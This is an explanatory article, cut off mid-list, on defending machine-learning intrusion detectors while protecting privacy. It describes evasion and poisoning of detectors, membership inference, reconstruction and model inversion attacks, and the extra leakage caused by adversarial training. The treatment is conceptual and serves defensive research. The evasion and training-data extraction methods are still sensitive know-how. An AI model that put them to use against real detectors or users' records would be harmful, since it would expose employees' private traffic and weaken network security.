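# Defending Machine-Learning Intrusion Detectors While Protecting User Privacy

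## How learned intrusion detectors work and whose data they hold

An intrusion detector watches network traffic or a computer's activity and flags attacks. Many detectors in use today match traffic against signatures, rules that experts write from past attacks. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari et al., 2024) explains that signatures raise few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has catalogued yet. A learned detector instead uses a statistical model. Engineers train the model on examples of traffic and hope that it will also catch attacks that no rule covers.

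In a working network, those examples are records of what employees, patients, students or customers did online, and most of them have nothing to do with an attack. Attackers have found ways to fool the models and to corrupt their training. Some defences against these attacks expose the records behind the model or need more records than the detector needed before. Securing a learned detector can therefore conflict with protecting privacy, although better security normally helps privacy because break-ins often leak personal data.

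### From a connection to an alert

Suppose an employee uploads scanned medical records to a fertility clinic's web portal during her lunch break at work. The upload leaves her company's network as several thousand packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which holds the content.

A sensor at the company's internet gateway captures packets and timestamps each one. A program called a flow meter then groups packets that have the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. It produces a flow record, which summarizes a connection without including its content. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes how the meter updates its counts with every packet. The meter closes the record when the connection ends,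 when no packet has arrived for a while (typically 15 to 30 seconds on a busy network) or when the connection reaches a maximum duration, usually 5 to 30 minutes. One long session can therefore produce several records.

Here is an invented record of the upload.

| Field | Value | What an observer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 10.20.4.17 | Which machine made the connection and, with the company's log of address assignments, which employee |
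| Destination address | 203.0.113.58 | That she contacted the clinic, if the server hosts nobody else |
| Source port | 52114 | Little alone, but it helps to match this record with another log of the same connection |
| Destination port, protocol | 443, TCP | The type of service, here probably encrypted web traffic |
| Start time | 10 March 2026, 12:41:07 | Over many records, her working hours and breaks |
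| Duration | 184.2 seconds | How long the exchange lasted |
| Packets sent / received | 9,410 / 4,120 | Which side did most of the sending |
| Bytes sent / received | 12,870,000 / 268,000 | That she uploaded something large |
| Mean gap between packets | 13.6 milliseconds | The kind of application, since video, typing and file transfer have different rhythms |
| Time to live (TTL) | 127 | Her operating system and her machine's position in the network |

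The last field needs some explanation. The sending computer sets the TTL, a counter, to a fixed starting value, and every router on the way lowers it by one. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, give the common starting values as 64 for Linux and Mac computers and 128 for Windows. A value of 127 thus suggests a Windows machine one router away. With enough records an outsider could draw a map of the company's network, so the organisation has something to lose here as well as the employee. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (2025) accordingly divides the sensitive content of traffic into identifiers such as addresses, properties such as TTL and packet size, and the topology of the network. (Whether an address alone counts as personal data is a legal question with more than one answer.)

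Software uses the record to compute features, which are the model's numerical inputs. One might be the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received, which is 48 to 1 here. The model turns the features into a score, and a score above a threshold raises an alert. A large upload produces much the same traffic pattern as the theft of files. If the model gives this connection a score of 0.91 and the threshold is 0.88, an analyst at the company looks up the machine and its user, and learns that a colleague is sending files to a fertility clinic.

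False alarms like this one are common because attacks are rare. A network might produce 2 million flow records a day, of which 200 belong to attacks. A detector that catches 95% of the attack records and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce 190 correct alerts and about 20,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) treats this mainly as a problem of overloaded analysts. It is also a privacy problem, since every false alert may lead someone to inspect a user's harmless connection.

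Flow records still expose much less than payloads do. El Mahdaouy and colleagues attribute the move to flow records to encryption, which hides payloads, and to privacy rules and the volume of traffic, though some organisations do decrypt and inspect content. Researchers usually also delete addresses before training, and Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, dropped ports and timestamps too. These deletions limit what the model can learn, but the company still stores the complete records because analysts need them to follow up alerts. It therefore holds its users' data in both the stored records and the trained model, and different people may have access to each.

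### What the models learn from

Some detectors train on records labelled as harmless or as attacks and learn to tell the two apart. Labelling the records can compromise privacy before training starts. Pekár and colleagues compare ways to get labels. Inspecting payloads gives good labels for unencrypted traffic, but the inspector sees fragments of content. Probing the remote server works on encrypted traffic but means scanning other people's machines. Generating traffic in a laboratory raises few privacy concerns, but models trained on it often do much worse on a real network.

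Other detectors learn only normal behaviour and flag whatever deviates from it, so they need no labelled attacks. However, Campos (2026) points out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that they tend to flag rare but harmless behaviour and may learn to treat an attack already under way as normal. Their training data is, by design, ordinary users' traffic.

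A malware classifier instead examines a file, such as a program or a document, and decides whether it is malicious. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists three datasets that researchers use to attack and test such classifiers: Ember for Windows programs, Contagio for PDF documents and DREBIN for Android apps. A PDF may contain personal data such as a letter or a medical report, and a list of the apps on somebody's phone can reveal a good deal about the owner. Host-based detectors fall between network detectors and malware classifiers. They run on a single computer and, in Campos's description, analyse its logs, processes and file activity. Most published research concerns network detectors, because public data for them are easier to get.

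### Attacks on the detector

Evasion means altering malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless. For example, an intruder who is copying files out of a company might split the transfer into small, slow connections that resemble web browsing. The attacker is the intruder, who needs at least control over their own traffic. In Zaro's experiments, the attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the size, number and timing of packets that the attacking machine sends, but could not change the victim's replies.

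Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates so that the trained detector fails. An intruder might send small, regular uploads for weeks while a detector is learning normal behaviour, so that a later theft looks routine. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs access to the training process. That access may be as simple as sending traffic that the defender will record. NIST cites a reported case from malware detection, in which attackers submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and caused it to misclassify the family.

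The damage from either attack depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's workings and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to defeat it. Tests against adaptive attackers matter most for judging a defence, because a defence that works only while secret may not work for long.

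### Attacks on the people in the training data

Three further attacks target the detector's training records rather than its verdicts. Besides an intruder, the attacker could be a vendor who hosts the model, a customer who buys access to it, a partner in joint training or someone who steals the model file.

Membership inference is an attack that infers whether a given record was in a model's training data. For example, someone who has a record of a connection to a fertility clinic submits it to a company's detector and gets an unusually confident answer. They infer that the detector was trained on the record, and therefore that the visitor works at the company. The attacker needs a candidate record and, in most published versions, only the ability to query the model.

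A reconstruction attack recovers training records, or their features, from a model or its gradients, which are the numerical corrections that training computes from each batch of records. If a hospital sends gradients to a server, the server's operator could try to reconstruct the sizes and timings of the hospital's connections. The attacker needs the gradients or some other access to the model, often including its parameters, but doesn't need a candidate record to test.

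Model inversion produces a typical example of a class. If a detector has a class for "normal traffic from the payroll server", an attacker can search for the input that the model assigns to that class with the most confidence, which gives a profile of the server's behavior. Depending on the method, this takes repeated queries or a copy of the model. The result resembles an average. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) reports that inverting image models yielded no specific training image, and that inversion in general cannot show whether a particular record was used in training. Usage of the term varies, and the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) uses "model inversion" as another name for attribute inference, in which an attacker who already knows part of a record deduces a missing sensitive field.

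Researchers use membership inference as the standard test of whether a model leaks. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, reviewed representative attacks and concluded that they are weak threats under realistic conditions, and that relying on them leads engineers to adopt defences that are stronger and more burdensome than necessary. This objection is somewhat stronger for flow records, because an attacker who can submit the complete record of a connection already knows when it took place, how long it lasted and how much data moved. Confirming membership adds only that the connection came from this particular network. That is still worth knowing in the clinic example, but not in most cases. A successful reconstruction attack is more worrying, because it gives the attacker records they did not already have.

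### Federated learning and differential privacy

Federated learning, one of two privacy techniques that come up repeatedly in work on detectors, lets several participants train one model together while each keeps its own data. Each participant trains on its own traffic and sends only the resulting model update to a server, which combines the updates and returns an improved model. A hospital can then learn from attacks on other hospitals without seeing their flow records. However, the updates are still computed from those records, and any participant can send a malicious update.

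Differential privacy guarantees that one unit of data changes the distribution of a computation's outputs only slightly. Engineers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training. A smaller value of a parameter called epsilon means a stronger guarantee, but the protection depends just as much on the choice of unit. If the unit is one flow record, an employee whose computer produces thousands of records a day gets little protection. Treating all of one person's records as the unit protects her much better but requires more noise. According to NIST, the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after studying how well an attacker could reconstruct individual answers from published tables. NIST also warns that models trained with differential privacy may be less accurate.

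### Measuring a detector

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attack records that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless records that it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, because lowering the detector's threshold raises both. Zaro therefore sets every detector's threshold so that it flags about 1% of harmless traffic and then compares detection rates.

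Many papers report an F1 score instead, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of alerts that are correct. A poor detector can still score well on it. On a test set that is half attacks, a detector that flags every connection scores 0.67. Atif and Ali found a similar problem when they applied a detector based on a language model to a network it had not been trained on. Its F1 looked moderate, but its false positive rate was 78%.

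Macro-F1 applies to detectors that name the type of attack. The evaluator computes F1 for each class and takes the plain average, so that a rare attack counts as much as a common one. Campos's results show why equal weighting is needed. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an average detection rate of 80.5% across ten classes of traffic with classes weighted by size, but only 38.2% with classes weighted equally. The model recognised the common classes and confused most of the others.

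Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. It is always measured against a particular attack and a particular limit on the size of the alterations, and a better attack can only lower it. For intrusion detectors, accuracy on attack records is what matters, since nobody disguises harmless traffic. Zaro limited most features to roughly double their original values and found that four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of altered attacks. Zaro then removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested the detectors on the missing family. Average detection fell to between 22.8% and 76.2%, and two detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not make up for this drop. High robust accuracy is therefore no evidence that a detector will recognise a new kind of attack.

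Much of the work on robust accuracy uses image classifiers, and its results may not hold for network traffic. An attacker can shift any pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but the features of a flow record have limits and depend on one another. Packet counts must be whole numbers, and the mean packet size must lie between the smallest and the largest. A result from images can at most justify running the same test on traffic.

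### Three datasets and their faults

In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) say that researchers rely on synthetic datasets because releasing real traffic has "severe privacy drawbacks" and because nobody can be sure which real connections were attacks. Three of these synthetic datasets recur in the research on protecting detectors.

UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015 and contains about 2.5 million flow records in ten classes, nine of them attacks. The rarest class, worms, has 174 records. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) reports that the data came from a commercial traffic generator, run in two sessions of 16 and 15 hours with 45 addresses on three networks. Different machines produced the harmless and the malicious traffic, so the two kinds of traffic have different TTL values. Flood and colleagues separated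 attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy using only TTL and protocol, so a model can score well by recognising the machine that sent the traffic.

CIC-IDS2017 has about 2.8 million flow records from a test network of 14 hosts. Its harmless traffic is synthetic, as *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) notes. Flood and colleagues found that 97% of the replies to its denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a server, were nearly identical in size because all the attacks hit the same default web page. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* documents further errors in how the dataset's makers ran the attacks, computed the features and assigned the labels. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), one general cause of wrong labels is marking traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses involved.

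Researchers usually test on CIC-IDS2017 by shuffling the records and setting some aside, which inflates scores because near-copies from the same attack end up in both the training and test data. Campos got an F1 of 0.997 with this method. When Campos instead kept each attack campaign entirely in either the training or the test data, the best F1 was 0.596. That test is harsh, since some attack tools then appeared only in the test data. On a corrected version of the dataset, this stricter procedure gave 0.949, which suggests that faulty data caused much of the drop.

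Edge-IIoTset comes from a physical testbed of industrial sensors and controllers and covers fourteen types of attack. Most studies use its curated files, which come with instructions for preparing the data. In *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, Galal (2026) found that data prepared this way reveals which traffic is malicious. The dataset's makers processed harmless and malicious traffic separately, and an empty field became "0" in one batch and "0.0" in the other. Because of this formatting difference, any one of four columns identifies every attack perfectly. After Galal removed the difference, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.950 and the weakest fell to 0.700. The curated files also omit which device produced each row, so a federated experiment that uses them cannot give each participant the traffic of its own devices.

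The shortcuts extend beyond these three. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested ten datasets, including UNSW-NB15 and the CIC collection, and found that the destination port alone separates attacks from harmless traffic with 70% to 100% accuracy.

These faults affect privacy results as well as detection results, though the literature on datasets rarely covers the effect on privacy. Membership inference tries to determine whether a record was in the training data, but it cannot distinguish a training record from an identical one that was left out. Zaro removed 18% of the records in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 because they were exact duplicates or had contradictory labels. An attack may therefore look weak on this dataset because of duplicates rather than because the model protects its training data. Scripted users also lack the unusual habits that make a real person's records stand out, so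 a model trained on real traffic could leak more than the benchmarks suggest.

### Leaking data and requiring data

A defence can reduce privacy even if the organisation collects no new data, because it may leak data the organisation already holds. For instance, changing how a model is trained can make its answers depend more on individual training records. Outsiders can then more easily infer whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference.

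A defence may also require data that the organisation would not otherwise collect. To catch somebody who is probing a detector for weaknesses, the operator may have to keep a history of every query and who sent it. This history can harm users even if nobody attacks the model, because a thief can steal it, a court can demand it and an employee can browse through it.

A leak and a requirement for more data therefore need different remedies. To reduce a leak, engineers can add noise or encrypt what leaves the organisation, then run the attack again to measure the improvement. When a defence requires more data, there is no attack success rate to reduce, so the relevant questions are whether it would work with less data, how soon the operator can delete the data, and who may read them in the meantime. Adding noise to the model does not protect the employee if the log still records her visit to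 the clinic in full.

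## Adversarial training and what it reveals about the training data

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, so that it resists such alterations. It is a standard defence against evasion, and it needs no new data about anybody, because engineers compute the altered inputs from records they already hold. In experiments on images, however, it weakened privacy by letting outsiders tell much more reliably whether a record had been in the training data. No published study appears to have tested for this effect in an intrusion detector or a malware classifier, so the reasons to expect it there come from how the method works and from results on other kinds of data.

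### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Suppose the training data include a record of a theft in which an intruder uploaded 13 megabytes in three minutes. Ordinary training reduces the loss on that exact record. If the next intruder pads the packets or sends them more slowly, the new record will differ slightly and the model may classify it as harmless.

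Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted variant of each record instead. Let x be a record's features, y its label, B(x) the set of permitted variants, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. For n training records, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

The maximum is a search for the variant that the current model gets most wrong, and the minimum is ordinary training on the variants it finds. Engineers alternate the two steps throughout training. Some versions of the method also include the ordinary loss on unaltered records in the sum.

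For images, B(x) usually contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed limit, such as 8 on a scale of 255. (Papers call this limit epsilon, but it is unrelated to the epsilon in differential privacy.) Finding the exact maximum of the loss over B(x) is usually too hard. The best-known approximation, projected gradient descent, moves the features a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves them back into B(x) if they have left it, and repeats. Other methods compute an upper bound on the loss over all of B(x) and train the model to minimise that bound. For some inputs the bound proves that no permitted alteration can change the model's answer, so researchers call these defences verifiable.

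### Why each record gains influence

Engineers want stable predictions around every input the model will meet, but the inner search runs only around training records. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) explains how this affects privacy. Adversarial training fixes the model's prediction across a neighbourhood of each record, rather than at one point as in ordinary training, much as if the engineers had added many slightly different copies of the record. The model therefore depends more on that record and would change more without it.

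They checked this by retraining the model without ten images, one per class, from the training set of CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They did this six times and measured how much the model's confidence changed on each of the 60 removed images. Confidence changed more in the adversarially trained model than in the ordinary one.

The stability also does not extend to new inputs. One adversarially trained CIFAR10 model classified 96% of altered training images correctly but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker can use this gap to infer whether a record was in the training data by altering the record and checking whether the model's answer changes.

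### How much more the models leak

Song and colleagues tested six defences, three that search for altered inputs and three verifiable ones. The simplest membership attack submits a record and guesses "member" if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. The researchers added two attacks designed for robust models. The first alters the record as an evader would and applies the threshold to the model's confidence in the altered version. The second works against verifiable defences and applies the threshold to the lowest confidence that the verified bound allows for any permitted variant of the record.

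Half of the test records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Membership advantage rescales the attack's accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1:

$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5)$$

An attack's advantage is the share of members it flags minus the share of non-members it flags. On Yale Face, a set of 2,414 photographs of 38 people, the best attack on the undefended model was right 55.85% of the time, which gives an advantage of 2 × 0.0585, or 11.70%. Against one of the verifiable defences, the accuracy was 76.05% and the advantage was 52.10%, about 4.5 times as large.

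| Data | Attack accuracy, undefended | Attack accuracy, most exposed defence | Advantage, undefended | Advantage, most exposed defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.85% | 76.05% | 11.70% | 52.10% | 4.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 57.12% | 64.49% | 14.24% | 28.98% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 57.43% | 75.67% | 14.86% | 51.34% | 3.5 |
| Phone motion sensors | 55.36% | 60.13% | 10.72% | 20.26% | 1.9 |

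The leak grew as the defence became stronger. When the researchers applied the inner search to none, half, three quarters and all of the CIFAR10 training images, the best attack's accuracy was 57%, 67%, 72% and 76%, respectively. With limits of 2, 4 and 8 on pixel changes, its accuracy was 67%, 72% and 76%.

These ratios are worst cases. On Yale Face, all six defences at least doubled the advantage, but on Fashion-MNIST the models trained with the three verifiable defences leaked less than the undefended model. They fitted their data poorly, classifying only 75% to 90% of the training images correctly, and so treated members and non-members much alike. A recent survey, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), still describes leakage as rising with robustness across both empirical and certified defences, but the Fashion-MNIST results show that this holds only when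 the model fits its training data well. Song and colleagues also chose each threshold to give the attack its highest accuracy, whereas a real attacker would have to estimate the threshold from models of their own.

### Robust features and reconstruction

Adversarial training may also make model inversion easier, for a different reason. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trace inversion to the kind of features a model relies on. A robust feature, which might be the shape of the jaw in a photograph of a face, still points to the correct label after somebody alters the input slightly. A non-robust feature, such as a faint pattern in the pixels, is generally invisible to people. It also helps to classify new images, but a tiny alteration can reverse it. Adversarial training pushes a model towards robust features, which an attacker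 needs to build a recognisable face.

The evidence comes from face-recognition models and an attacker who has a complete copy of the model. The study compared 18 models, some undefended and the rest using one of three defences against inversion. The models that leaked less were also easier to fool. Each percentage point less leakage was associated with a loss of 0.31, 5.4 or 0.91 points of robust accuracy, depending on whether the test used relatively large, medium or very small alterations. The 5.4 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 58.3, and the calculation fits four predictors to only 18 models.

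A second experiment supports a causal link. The researchers trained ten networks, half of them with an extra term that rewards non-robust features, roughly the reverse of adversarial training. The extra term cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 6.5%, but it also made the models easy to evade, so the technique would suit a photo service better than an intrusion detector.

Memorisation matters less for inversion than one might expect. Torp and colleagues scrambled the labels of a face dataset and trained a network until it had memorised 99.6% of them. Inversion failed because the network had learned nothing general about anybody's face. Membership inference would be trivial on the same network. An attacker who knew a record's scrambled label could check whether the network reproduced it. The network did so for 99.6% of training records and would do so for about 0.1% of others. A detector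 that passes an inversion test may therefore fail a membership test.

Some defences seemed to escape the trade-off by disrupting the gradients that inversion attacks follow. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) suspected that the attacks were failing for technical reasons, so they changed the attack's loss function and multiplied its step size by ten. The success rate against one such defence rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. On the same face dataset, the changes raised leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for every model except those trained to prefer non-robust features. With the changed attack, robust accuracy predicted the leakage of models outside the original comparison better than before, though still far from perfectly.

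The same study includes adversarially trained models, but the evidence from them is harder to interpret. An attack counts as successful if a separate classifier recognises the person in the reconstructed face. With the usual classifier, the standard attack succeeded on 82.3% of targets for the undefended model and only 43.0% for the more strongly adversarially trained one. When an adversarially trained classifier evaluated the same reconstructions, the success rates were 46.3% and 90.1%, respectively. Smith and colleagues treat neither classifier as correct, and one that relies on robust features may give higher scores to faces built from robust features. A third measure, the distance between the reconstructions and real photographs of the person, is also inconclusive. Under the strongest attacks, the undefended model's reconstructions were the closest on one dataset, while those of the mildly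 adversarially trained model were slightly closer on the other. The evidence that adversarial training worsens membership inference is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worsens inversion.

### Are membership attacks overrated?

Song and colleagues' attacks use the same threshold for every record, even though some records are easy to classify whether or not the model has seen them. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this. The attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target, half with the candidate record and half without it. The two groups show how confident a model usually is about this record in each case. The attacker then calculates how much more likely the target's confidence would be if the record had been in its training data than if it had not, and flags the record if this ratio is high enough.

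In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests overstated LiRA's power. The target models were far too confident about their training records, and evaluators set the attack's threshold using data from the target that an outsider would not have. Half of the candidate records in these tests came from the training set, and few evaluators checked whether repeating the attack would flag the same records.

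To address overconfidence, the researchers used stronger regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training records too closely. In the usual CIFAR10 set-up, the average loss was 71 times higher on test images than on training images. Stronger regularisation cut this ratio to 1.9 and raised test accuracy from 93.6% to 94.1%. The share of members that LiRA identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. When the researchers instead started from a model already trained on other images, the share was 0.5%.

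The share of members among the candidates matters just as much. If that share is π, and the attack flags a share T of members and a share F of non-members, then the proportion of flagged records that really are members is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

If the strongest attack on Yale Face errs equally often on members and non-members, its true-positive rate T is 76.05% and its false-positive rate F is 23.95%. Among 10,000 candidates of whom 100 are members, it would flag about 76 members and 2,371 non-members. Its precision would be 3.1%, although its accuracy on a balanced test was 76%. The table repeats the calculation for other attacks.

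| Attack and target | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision if 50% are members | If 10% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, undefended | 55.85% | 44.15% | 55.9% | 12.3% | 1.3% |
| Yale Face, most exposed defence | 76.05% | 23.95% | 76.1% | 26.1% | 3.1% |
| LiRA, usual CIFAR10 model | 10.27% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 50.9% |
| LiRA, regularised model | 2.72% | 0.1% | 96.5% | 75.2% | 21.6% |
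| LiRA, regularised and pretrained model | 0.52% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 36.7% | 5.0% |

An attack that finds few members but rarely flags anyone else can be more dangerous than one with higher average accuracy. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains that researchers now usually report the share of members found at a low false positive rate for this reason. Song and colleagues reported average accuracy, so their results show that adversarial training increases overall leakage, but not how many people an attacker could confidently identify.

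The right value of π depends on the attacker. An attacker who holds nationwide records of connections to a fertility clinic, and wants to know which came from one company, has a very small share of members among those records. A dishonest employee at the company's internet provider might hold records almost entirely from the company's network, so π could be high. However, that employee already knows most of what a successful attack would reveal.

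LiRA still posed a privacy risk under the stricter conditions. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues set thresholds using only shadow models and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. For the regularised CIFAR10 models with 1% members, precision averaged 66.5% but varied widely between models. The attack flagged only 0.22% of members, or about one in 450, but a record it flagged was far more likely to be a member than one chosen at random.

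Which people's records LiRA flags depends partly on chance. The researchers trained the models twelve times with the same settings and different random seeds. LiRA flagged 4,833 records in at least one run but only 367 in all twelve. This weakens any claim about a particular record. An organisation that retrains its detector every week and lets outsiders query each version could also expose different records each time.

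These findings do not contradict Song and colleagues, because the configurations that Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues describe do not include adversarial training. Their results show that leakage falls when engineers prevent overfitting. Adversarially trained models are prone to overfitting, and *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) identifies it as the cause of their extra vulnerability. A defender who adopts adversarial training may therefore lose some of the protection that regularisation gives an ordinary model.

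Researchers also disagree about how much an attacker gains from a copy of the model. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues consider attacks that only query the model nearly as effective as those that look inside it. *LeakBoost* (2026) suggests that inside access can help considerably. It uses the model's internal representations to generate an image that exposes membership more clearly, then passes the image to an existing attack. On image classifiers, this raised the attack's AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A model that looks safe today may not yet have been tested against a strong attack, which is a particular concern if customers receive the detector as a file they can open.

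### Reducing the leak

Song and colleagues tried a regularisation method designed for adversarial training, which brings the model's outputs on altered and unaltered images closer together. On Yale Face, it reduced the best attack's accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%. The model also classified more altered test images correctly, 88.5% instead of 77.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered ones fell by about two points. On Fashion-MNIST, the attack's accuracy fell almost to that of guessing, and the model's accuracy on unaltered images fell by four points. Robustness and privacy can therefore improve together, and they leave open whether the conflict between the two is fundamental. However, the regularised Yale Face model still had more than twice the membership advantage of the undefended one.

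The same study also tested temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This makes the confidence less extreme without changing the predicted label. The membership attacks became less accurate as the constant grew. Scaling does little harm to a detector, since the operator can move the alert threshold to match. But some membership attacks need only the predicted label, and anyone who has the model file can undo the scaling.

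Differential privacy limits each record's influence directly, though it may weaken robustness. More training data should also help, because a model that learns from more records usually depends less on each one. The attack was 57% accurate against Song and colleagues' undefended CIFAR10 model when it was trained on all the training images, and 72% accurate against a smaller network trained on a fifth of them. For an intrusion detector, reducing the leak this way means keeping more users' connections for longer.

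### What carries over to network traffic

The training objective is not specific to images, and two of these studies include tabular data, which is also the format of flow records. In Song and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training nearly doubled the membership advantage on phone-sensor data with 561 numerical features per sample. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested a shopping dataset with 600 features per record. Regularisation, the main remedy, reduced the share of members that LiRA identified at a 0.1% false positive rate from 4.5% to 0.8%, and lowered test accuracy from 94.9% to 93.2%.

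In the sensor experiment, every feature could move by the same small amount independently of the others. An intruder altering network traffic must keep the attack working and the record consistent, and in Zaro's experiments could alter only about half of the features. *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* applies such limits to traffic from internet-connected devices by training on alterations that comply with network protocols. Attacks that sought any wrong answer then succeeded 11.2% of the time, and the classifier's ordinary accuracy was 97.4%. The headline results cover accuracy, robustness and speed, but not privacy. Fixing some features shrinks the neighbourhood around each record, which should reduce what the model leaks about its training data. But the features that can change may change a lot, since Zaro let most of them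 roughly double, and larger alterations increased the leak in images. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Only attackers have a reason to disguise their traffic, so engineers can run the inner search on attack records alone, which may better protect users' privacy. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the leak shrank when fewer records went through the search. The added influence might also fall mainly on the attack records, leaving those of ordinary employees about as exposed as before, though nobody seems to have tested this. Restricting the search would not protect victims whose connections appear in the attack records, and it is not an option for detectors that learn only normal behaviour, which have no attack records to alter.

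The argument about robust features is harder to apply to intrusion detection. In face images, non-robust features protect privacy because people cannot see them. In a flow record, every feature is a labelled number, such as a duration or a byte count, and an analyst can read a non-robust feature as easily as a robust one. A detector that relied on non-robust features would therefore be easier to evade and would not necessarily protect privacy.

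Flow records also resemble one another much more than photographs of different people do. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks frequently flag non-members that are similar to a member. On traffic, an attack might establish only that the training data contained some connection like the candidate. If the similar records came from the employee's other uploads to the clinic, the attacker would correctly infer that she had sent data there, even though the candidate record was not in the training data. If they came from a colleague uploading holiday photographs, the attacker would have learned nothing about the clinic.

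Few studies have taken direct measurements on security models. In *Privacy Benchmarking of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ayoubi, Blanc and colleagues (2025) say that researchers have paid too little attention to privacy attacks when evaluating detectors. They added a systematic privacy test to FREIDA, a tool for reproducible evaluation of learned detectors, and validated it on established datasets. Their work covers membership inference and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) also studies membership inference, on models used to find flaws in source code.

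The closest result on traffic comes from *A Membership Inference and Adversarial Attack Defense Framework for Network Traffic Classifiers* (2024), which tests one defence against both membership inference and evasion on two traffic datasets and four models. The defence adds noise to the input features, varying the amount with each feature's sensitivity. It cut the success rate of membership inference from 64.9% to 54.4% and the evasion rate from 86.1% to 23.2%. If half the test records were members, the membership advantage fell from 29.8% to 8.8%. Traffic classifiers can therefore leak membership, and one defence can reduce both leakage and evasion. The defence is not adversarial training, however, so the result does not show whether adversarial training would increase the leak.

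The missing experiment would be fairly simple. An engineer would train the same detector twice on a corrected dataset without duplicates, once normally and once adversarially, with the adversarial training limited to alterations an intruder could really make. The engineer would then run LiRA against both versions, using thresholds taken from shadow models. The important figure is the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1%, reported separately for attack records and harmless ones. The scripted users in the public datasets would probably make the leak look smaller than it is, so at least one run should use real traffic. Only an organisation that already holds its users' records can do that.

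## Federated training: recovering users' traffic from shared gradients

In federated learning, participants share model updates instead of their traffic, but a server that receives an update can often reconstruct the traffic records used to compute it. An intruder who obtains those records can use them to disguise an attack. In *FedDef*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated both steps against intrusion detectors and proposed a defence. Their work suggests that protecting privacy can also improve security here, since a defence that hides users' traffic leaves the intruder without records to imitate.

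### One round of joint training

An organisation that has never suffered a particular attack has no examples of it to train on. In *PROTEAN*, Chennoufi, Han and colleagues (2025) divided two public collections of industrial and 5G traffic unevenly among ten simulated participants to measure how much joint training helps. One participant had no examples of four classes of attack. A model trained only on that participant's data detected none of the four, while the joint model correctly classified between 77% and 100% of each. The results also depend on how participants combine their models. In the most uneven division of the industrial data, plain averaging reached 54% accuracy with all classes weighted equally, while PROTEAN, which also shares a numerical summary of each class, reached 93%.

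Suppose that three hospitals train a detector together. One round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every hospital.
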